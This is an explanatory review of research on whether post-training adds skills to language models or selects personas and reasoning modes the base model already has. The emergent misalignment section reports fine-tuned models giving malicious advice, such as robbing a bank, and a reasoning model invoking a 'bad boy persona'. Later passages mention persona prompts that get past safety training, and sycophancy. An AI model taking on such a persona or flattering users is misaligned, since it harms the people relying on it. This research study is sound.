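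The first direction was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, with the Assistant close to them. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average activation over the other roles.

Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. The test covered only identity, so we don't know whether the steered model was any better at finding bugs.

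The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using the answers that the post-trained version had written. The three main directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated directions in such a large space score close to 0. So the base model distinguished these characters when it read their words, but the analysis didn't measure how often it would write like them.

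Lu and colleagues also took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant, the models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. They also mentioned agreeable traits more often, such as being friendly or kind. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is mainly based on helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, and that post-training added associations such as being an AI.

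Some details fit the idea that the Assistant is a competent author. Gemma's Assistant was close to traits like "methodical" and "conscientious" and far from "disorganized", and Llama's was far from the fool and the procrastinator. But the Assistant was also far from poets and pirates, who aren't necessarily careless. None of the three main directions cleanly separates skilled people from unskilled ones. Gemma's second direction comes closest, with amateurs and bartenders at one end and theorists and perfectionists at the other, but Lu and colleagues interpret it as running from informal to systematic.

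This method could also have missed a direction for skill, because the questions were meant to bring out differences in character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. An expert and a beginner might answer that question similarly.

### Wrong answers that change a model's character

The best evidence that training can select a persona comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

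Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Each training set had about 6,000 examples. The researchers then gave the models 44 prompts on other matters. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers didn't have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, and the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

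Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million directions, called latents, of which at most 64 were active for any token. Many latents correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers found the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

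The most effective latent normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes these characters more active because they would give the wrong answers in the training set, and that this also brings out their other traits.

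Marks and colleagues discuss a result that supports this explanation. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned.

The strong version of the argument requires skill to be a trait of a persona, as malice is. A wrong answer can come from someone who wants to mislead or someone who doesn't know better, but none of the ten latents corresponds to an ignorant or careless person. Wang and colleagues selected latents for their effect on misalignment, so they would probably have discarded a latent that represented carelessness. GPT-4o also wrote the wrong answers on request, which may have made the errors look deliberate.

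Their experiments with human mistakes are closer to the case of a careless author. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on low-quality mathematics answers written by people, the toxic persona was not very active, and misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent. A more direct test of the strong version would be to train a model on honest mistakes in mathematics and see whether it then makes more mistakes in, say, chemistry.

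### Does a change of persona change accuracy?

Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering it toward a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. However, satirists say false things on purpose, so this steering is more like asking a model to play a weak student than making it less skilled. The result shows that a persona direction can lower accuracy, which is much easier than raising it.

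They also found that the misalignment was easy to undo. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. Within 35 steps of four examples each, both had almost stopped giving malicious answers. But by the end of training, the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Training on health advice restored good character across other subjects more completely than it restored good programming. This is only one comparison, and writing secure code is a habit as well as a skill, but if the strong version were true, we would expect the two to improve together.

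Lu and colleagues measured ability directly while testing a method they call activation capping. It sets a floor τ for the projection on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is below τ, the method adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, setting τ to 4 would move h from (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6).

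With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training. Performance didn't fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. This is less impressive because Lu and colleagues chose these settings from many, partly for preserving performance.

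The result is also weak evidence about whether the Assistant is a more skilled persona. In the researchers' simulated conversations, technical questions and requests for well-defined tasks already kept models close to the Assistant, so a floor near the Assistant's typical position would change the activations much less on a mathematics test than on a harmful role-play prompt. Accuracy could therefore stay the same even if moving along the axis affects skill.

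Researchers could learn more by steering a base model toward the Assistant and giving it mathematics problems, or by steering a post-trained model moderately away and checking whether it solves fewer. Lu and colleagues only had their base models describe themselves. They report that output quality fell when they steered post-trained models far from the Assistant, but strong steering can make a model incoherent without changing its persona. Wang and colleagues therefore limited their steering so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

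### Steering a base model through its reasoning

Steering has produced large gains in accuracy when researchers targeted reasoning steps instead of character. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compares base models with "thinking" models, which post-training has taught to reason at length before answering. The study first used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, which are meant to capture operations like checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.

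For each category, they then trained a vector that steers the base model toward that kind of step. Finally, they combined the two models. The base model writes the answer, while software compares the next token each model would choose. Only when the choices differ does the software use the thinking model's activations to select a category and add that category's vector to the base model's activations.

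The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a base model. R1-Distill-32B was fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered base | Thinking | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
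| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Over three mathematics tests, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but this matches the scores they give only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the figures for the distilled models may instead be low because their method failed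 to find the right vectors.

These results fit the middle version of the argument, in which the modes are strategies, better than the strong version. If the vectors worked by making the author more competent in general, it shouldn't matter much which one the software added. But when Venhoff and colleagues chose the category at random, the share of the gap closed on two tests fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The remaining improvement may come from something the vectors share, which could be a general persona or just a tendency to write longer solutions.

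*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) also treats such habits separately. It used different vectors to control backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples in distilled models. The network doesn't seem to need a single mechanism to control all three, even though a careful person might do them all.

In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, the thinking model takes part in generating every token, so the base model isn't reasoning on its own. The software steers only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers argue that this conveys too little information to dictate correct answers. By one count, though, the choice of which tokens to steer and which category to use for each could carry up to about 430 bits in a 500-token solution with 10% of tokens steered and 15 categories, while a three-digit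 answer needs only ten. The vectors are probably too crude to specify a number, but they could turn the base model away from a mistake it was about to make.

As in Yue and colleagues' comparison, badly formatted answers may also have lowered the base models' scores, which would explain some of the gap that steering closed. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.5%, although a larger model is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic.

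Even with these reservations, the result changes what mode selection might mean, because the steered model switches between kinds of steps within an answer, while the mixture formula gives each answer a single mode. Knowing when to check a calculation or abandon an approach is arguably a large part of being good at mathematics. If reinforcement learning teaches that, it has added an ability, even if the base model could already carry out each step.

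### Answers that a model represents but doesn't give

A model can also become more accurate by making better use of information already in its activations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Linear probes on every model's activations could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several base models gave poor answers, which post-training corrected.

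That could be a change from a careless persona to a careful one. But post-training made the answers worse on average in another task, in which the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the two kinds of text well. Laubrock measured the decline with d′, the distance in standard deviations between a judge's average responses to the two kinds of text, and found that it fell by 0.34.

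When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgments of chat messages became systematically wrong. A generally more competent persona should have improved on both tasks, or at least not got worse at either. People are poor at recognising AI text, so imitating a capable person might not have helped, but that doesn't explain why the judgments of chat messages got worse. The model seems to have learned a particular way to use the information it represented, rather than become a better judge.

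### Why reused representations are easier to find

Much of this research suggests that post-training reuses what the base model had already learned, but the methods are better at finding old representations than new ones. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's base model and then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning changes an activation by Δh, the autoencoder describes the change as

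Δh = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + e

where each d is a direction in the old dictionary, each c is the change in its activity, and e is whatever the dictionary can't express. A newly learned feature could end up mostly in e. The researchers would still get a list of old latents that had become more active, and the list would look like evidence of reuse.

This doesn't undermine the finding about the toxic persona, because subtracting that latent suppressed the misalignment, but it does mean we can't use the dictionary to measure how much else was new. Wang and colleagues expected most representations to survive because their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and they note that longer training may require other tools. One option is a crosscoder, which learns a dictionary from both models at once and can include features that only one of them has. Lu and colleagues' evidence has a similar limitation. An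 axis taken from a post-trained model can show what the base model shares with it, but abilities that post-training added elsewhere in the network may not appear on that axis.

A method that measures change directly is less exposed to this problem. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified the region of a model's activations associated with a behaviour and followed it through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning moved and reshaped the region considerably. Training on rewards largely left it in place and changed how often the model's activations entered it or how strongly it affected the output. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' contrast between the two kinds of training, and the method can evidently detect new structure, since it detected the changes from fine-tuning. But the behaviours studied were repetition and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing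 with the user), and learning to solve harder problems may change a network more than learning to stop flattering people does.

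## Other explanations of the same gains

Post-training could raise pass@1 without making a model imitate a more competent author. It might concentrate probability on answers that were already likely, cancel out scattered mistakes, put answers where the grading software can find them, or let the model do more calculation before it answers. Researchers can test for each of these effects, often without training a model.

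### Sharpening whole answers

Lowering the temperature sharpens a model's choice of each token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sharpen whole answers instead, by sampling from the power distribution

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z(x)

where α is greater than 1 and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) shows the difference with answers of two tokens, each either a or b. The model starts with a 60% of the time. After an a it writes another a with probability 0.9, and after a b it is equally likely to write either token. At α = 2, or the matching temperature of 1/2, the probabilities are:

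| Method | aa | ab | ba | bb | Any answer starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |
| Power distribution | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

At the first token, temperature sampling uses only the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The power distribution also depends on how probable each full answer is, and no single answer starting with b is very probable. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a plausible step can leave only doubtful continuations.

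For real answers, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du avoid it with an old technique called Metropolis–Hastings. The software writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and compares the new version y′ with the old version y. It keeps the new one with probability

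min(1, [p(y′ | x) / p(y | x)]^α × q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y))

where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current text is y. The ratio of the q terms corrects for versions that the rewriting step produces too readily. If that ratio is 1 and α = 4, the software always keeps a more probable version and keeps one that is half as probable one time in 16. After ten such attempts, it adds the next block. An answer of average length costs about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but the method needs no training, verifier or example problems.

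Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and all scores are percentages:

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
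| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

(The two models' identical starting scores on HumanEval and GPQA may be a copying error.)

On MATH-500, power sampling produced about 87% of GRPO's gain, and low temperature alone produced 67% of the gain for one model and 54% for the other. Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k.

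Qwen2.5 may have memorised some of MATH-500, though, and memorised answers are likely to be among a model's most probable outputs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and harder problems. On MATH-500, power sampling produced only 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning for Qwen3-4B, 19% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Llama 3.2 3B. On the AIME, it did not consistently beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

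The percentages are lower partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled their base models at a temperature of 0.6, so the baseline already included some sharpening. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because Karan and Du's method still closed 61% and 70% of the gap between low-temperature sampling and GRPO.

Sharpening a model by lowering its temperature never changes which token is most probable, so if training did only that, the trained model and its base would always agree on the top token. In another experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B's base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's top choice wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they used the base model's own top choice at such points, after the same opening word, pass@1 was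 14.7%. So 3.7 points of the 8.4-point gain required tokens that the base model didn't favour.

### Self-improvement and short answers

Models can also improve by training on their own judgments, even though these contain no new information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that this is possible because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. For example, a model can quickly compute the probability of a finished answer, but finding its most probable answer can be extremely hard. Training can store the results of that search so that the model doesn't have to repeat it.

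In their simplest version, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the base model. Sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. Fine-tuning on answers selected in this way also improved the models they tried. If we put the same reward into the earlier formula for the best model under a KL penalty, we get

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(log π₀(y | x) / β) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

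which is the power distribution again. A β of 1/3 gives α = 4. This training can raise accuracy only if the model's probable answers tend to be correct, and *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the best amount of sharpening differs from one question to the next for this reason.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) trained models toward the power distribution with a reward of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B's base model collapsed into very short answers. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the reward penalizes length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred have 0.00003. The instruction-tuned version didn't collapse, and its MATH-500 score rose to 78.4%, from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling.

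Talwar and colleagues also found that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. They tested the sampler described in *Power-SMC* (2026), which runs 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's. It scored 70.6% on MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, while a cruder method that kept the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens scored 70.0%. The gains seem to come from choosing probable answers among those of normal length, and they might disappear with a perfect sampler.

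Answer length helps to separate sharpening from mode selection. Exact sharpening of whole answers favours short ones, but reinforcement learning by Zhang, Lu and colleagues doubled the average length of an AIME answer, from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. Mode selection can favour a longer way of working even if each long answer is less probable than a short one.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose three chess players each find the right move 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are only two moves to choose from. If they vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

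0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three players are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With five such players, it is right 68.3% of the time. If all the players make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one player. If each player is right only 40% of the time, voting makes things worse, and a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time. When there are many possible moves, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several others.

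A model trained on many players' games can in effect take a vote among the players, even if no one designed it to. In an idealised case, it learns the average of their move probabilities. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the model samples from this average, it can't beat the best player, because its expected score is the mean of the players' expected scores. At a temperature near zero, it picks the move with the highest average probability and can beat every player it learned from.

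The players don't need to be good at the same things. Suppose one player always finds the right opening move and another always finds the right endgame move, but each picks at random among ten moves, including the right one, in the other phase. If a test has equal numbers of both positions, each player is right 55% of the time. A model that averages the two players gives the right move a probability of 0.55 in every position, so at temperature zero it is always right.

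To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a rating limit. With a limit of 1000 or 1300, the networks reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues relate this to a lack of diversity in the data, though a network this small may be unable to play much better than 1500. Most of the benefit of low temperature came from a small share of positions, as we would expect if the vote mainly removed occasional blunders.

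Selecting a skilled author can't explain these results. If no player in the data was rated above 1000, imitating the best one would give a rating of about 1000. Averaging should work even when all the authors are equally skilled, whereas selection needs some to be better than others. But averaging depends on authors making different errors, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) concludes that low temperature removes errors only if they are uncorrelated. It should not remove common misconceptions, because many careless authors give the same wrong answer.

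In chess, a low temperature sharpens the distribution over whole moves. Written solutions rarely match word for word, so researchers usually sample several and take the most common final answer, which is called self-consistency. Sharpening the distribution over whole solutions can favour a different answer. Suppose a model has three different correct solutions with probability 0.2 each and one wrong solution with probability 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread thinly over others. The correct answer has 60% of the probability and usually wins a vote. At α = 4, the three correct solutions have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and the wrong one has 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the correct answer's share falls to 37%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found such conflicts in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Applying power sampling before the vote lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of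 model and test, by up to 18.5 points.

The gains from voting are limited because the most common answer can be wrong even when another answer is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the most common of 16 answers was right in 78.4% of cases, while at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7%. In 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least one of the other answers was right.

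If post-training only averaged out errors, it would make the base model's most common answer more frequent but wouldn't replace it with a different one. We can test this by comparing the most common answer to each problem before and after training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report how often that answer was right for Qwen3-4B, with 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems. The base model's most common answer was right on 20 problems (16.7%), which closes 72% of the gap between its pass@1 and the trained model's. But the trained model's most common answer was right on 31. Some of the most common answers will have changed by chance, and longer or better formatted answers may have contributed, but averaging out the base model's errors doesn't seem enough to explain the difference.

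### Answers that the grader can't read

A base model can work out the right answer and still be marked wrong because it puts the answer in the wrong place, starts another question, or rambles until it reaches the length limit. If post-training corrected only these habits, the model would score higher, but its reasoning would be no better than before. The mixture formula would count this gain as mode selection, because answers in a format the grader can't read have a measured accuracy of zero.

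Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of several exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Some scores rose and others fell. For example, GRE quantitative reasoning rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for free-response questions, because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

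If RLHF had selected a generally more competent author, we would have expected the multiple-choice average to rise too. The result is some evidence against the strong version of the argument, at least for the RLHF of 2023. It is weak evidence about later training on reasoning, since a multiple-choice exam may not require much written work.

The prompt's template, the fixed text around a question, can determine whether a base model answers at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested several base models with the template that DeepSeek used for its reinforcement learning. A suitable template made Llama and DeepSeek models better at answering, but Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every question. If the template is unsuitable, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's default prompt is, some of the gain from post-training may only be recovery from a poor start.

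Zhang, Lu and colleagues' training records allow a rough estimate of how much format can contribute. At the first step, 7.1% of Qwen3-4B's answers to the training problems were correct, and 40.8% had no valid final answer. If the model had finished those invalid answers properly and they had been right as often as the others, accuracy would have been 12.0%. At step 460, the checkpoint they used, accuracy was 50.3%, and 2.7% of answers were invalid. On this assumption, format explains about 5 points of the 43-point gain. Format can matter much more on easy problems, where the model often has the right answer to present. In Gan and Isola's experiment on GSM8K, for example, repaired formatting accounted for more of the score than newly correct answers.

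Researchers could separate gains in format from gains in reasoning by adding a line such as "The final answer is" to the base model's own reasoning, so that it commits to an answer, and then grading the results leniently. Any remaining gain from post-training would have to come from something other than format. Researchers studying mode selection should make this comparison first, because a better-formatted answer can easily look like the work of a more careful author.

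### More computation for each answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps, as in Karpathy's population example, lets it do more computation on the same question. This could raise accuracy even if the model's shorter answers were already as careful as it could make them.

A large gain doesn't always require much longer answers. In Karan and Du's comparison on MATH-500, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 28.9 points while the model's average answer grew by 12%, from 600 to 671 tokens. Length is a more plausible cause on the AIME, where answers in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' study doubled in length and pass@1 nearly doubled.

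Making a model pause and reconsider doesn't automatically help. The trained Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer, while its base model wrote it 0.3 times. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule, pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another rule inserted the word whenever it was among the model's five most probable tokens, and every answer with six or more insertions was wrong. The trained model evidently writes "Wait" in better places than either rule did.

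Long reasoning is a mode if it is a recognisable way of answering that the base model already has and that a cue can bring out. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows this with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to open its answer with "Okay". Starting the base model's answers with well-chosen tokens made it competitive with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the data for a late stage of pre-training, "Chicken" became a cue for reasoning.

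Nothing about the word "chicken" suggests a competent author, so the cue works because it is associated with a kind of text. That supports the middle version of the argument. It doesn't rule out personas entirely, because the texts that followed the cue may have had authors with a recognisable style.

An opening word was less effective for Qwen3-4B on the AIME than for Olmo 3 on MATH-500. Starting the base model with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. This increase is uncertain, because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. The AIME problems were harder, and Olmo 3's late pre-training data included worked reasoning, so its long mode may have been better developed.

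Training may do more than make the base model's existing style of long answers more common. It may make the model reason for longer than it ever did before, or make each long answer more accurate. One could test this by starting the base model in its long style and comparing its answers with the trained model's on the same problems, with the same token limit. If the two were equally accurate, training would only have made the long style more common. If the trained model's advantage disappeared when both had to answer briefly, added computation would be the better explanation. If the advantage persisted at every length, it would have to come from better decisions during the reasoning.

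## Skills that reinforcement learning adds

Sharpening, voting and better formatting all improve results by using skills the base model already has. To show that reinforcement learning adds a skill, researchers need evidence that the base model lacked it. They can never prove this outright, because a language model assigns some probability to every possible solution. Calling a skill "already there" therefore means little without specifying how many samples the model is allowed.

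Tests commonly allow a model 128 or 256 attempts, which is fairly few. A model that fails all 256 probably has a success rate below 1.2%, but it could still have a rare skill that the test missed.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 times in 100,000. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time. The effect of this improvement depends on the length of the task:

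| Steps | Success at 90% per step | At least one success in 256 attempts at 90% | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 73% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 36.6% |

On ten-step tasks, the improvement would look like a gain in pass@1 that the base model could match with a few more attempts. On hundred-step tasks, it would look like a new skill, because researchers would need about 113,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the base model succeed once.

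Whether this counts as mode selection depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the base model has a competent mode that gets 99% of steps right and a careless one that gets 80% right. If it uses the competent mode for 53% of steps, it gets about 90% of steps right on average. If it also picks a mode anew at each step, training can raise its accuracy per step to 99% just by making it always pick the competent mode. That improvement would come entirely from selection, even though the base model almost never produced a complete solution.

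A persona should last for a whole answer, though. The base model would then be competent from start to finish in 53% of its attempts and complete the task in about 19%. So if a base model fails a long task hundreds of times, training can't have selected a competent persona that the model often adopts. If no persona gets single steps right 99% of the time, training must have improved the steps themselves. Researchers could check whether one does by testing the base model on single steps from correct solutions, using many different prompts.

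Whichever explanation is right, completing the hundred-step task is a new ability for anyone who needs the task done, even if it comes from selection at each step.

### Longer problems than any in pre-training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) say ProRL's gains came from tasks the base model did badly on, namely two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy. Longer training isn't enough by itself, since the overtraining study found that 20 passes over the same problems reduced coverage.

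In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their models learned. They pre-trained networks with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo. The problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final number were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

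The researchers then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, whichever problems they used for training. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the base model sometimes succeeded within 128 attempts. Training on these problems raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard produced no such gains.

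Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile their results with those of Yue and colleagues, who tested mathematics and code that pre-training covers well. In their view, reinforcement learning sharpens familiar skills and adds new ones only at the edge of what a model can already do. Their claim about familiar skills is weaker than it looks, because the base models had almost reached the maximum pass@128 on short problems, which left little room for improvement.

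The longer problems combine familiar operations, but the base model must have become less reliable at each operation once problems were longer than those it had learned from. Its pass@128 was close to the maximum at 10 operations. If reliability per operation were constant and all problems of a given length were equally hard, a pass@128 of 5% at 15 operations would mean the model got each operation right about 59% of the time, and pass@128 at 10 operations would be only about 50%. Reinforcement learning at least partly corrected this loss of reliability, and the improvement carried over to problems longer than those in the training set.

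Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer to a new setting. They pre-trained models on problems of all lengths in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second, then used both settings in reinforcement learning. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, the models didn't learn to solve longer problems there. When it made up 1%, or about 100 million of 10 billion tokens, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

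Some of what reinforcement learning seems to add can come from earlier training instead. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, which here meant more next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Pass@1 on these problems was highest when most of the computation went to mid-training and a little to reinforcement learning. A larger share of reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where using both methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

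### Combining known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn to combine skills that it has only used separately. The skills were functions that transform strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, then f turns "abc" into "cba", and g(f("abc")) is "cbaa". The model first learned individual functions through next-token training. After reinforcement learning on combined functions, it could solve combinations it hadn't seen, including some with more functions than any training problem.

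The skill also transferred to a different task without practice at combining steps in that task, but only if the model already knew the task's basic skills.

In a blog version of the study, Yuan and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning on single functions alone, the model became very good at them but still failed to combine them. This is a problem for the strong version of the argument from mixed authors, since rewards for correct single functions should also favour a careful author, and a careful author should do better on combinations. The middle version can explain the result if the useful mode is a procedure, such as writing down the inner function's output before applying the outer function. Training on single functions would not favour that procedure, because they don't require it.

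Yuan and colleagues also report that next-token training on the same data produced none of these improvements. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found a similar difference in an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols, where fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped early on and then levelled off. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning creates skills, because fine-tuning on correct answers also did worse than reinforcement learning in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where much of what changed was the choice of format. The rewriting study has better evidence on this question. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, its model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

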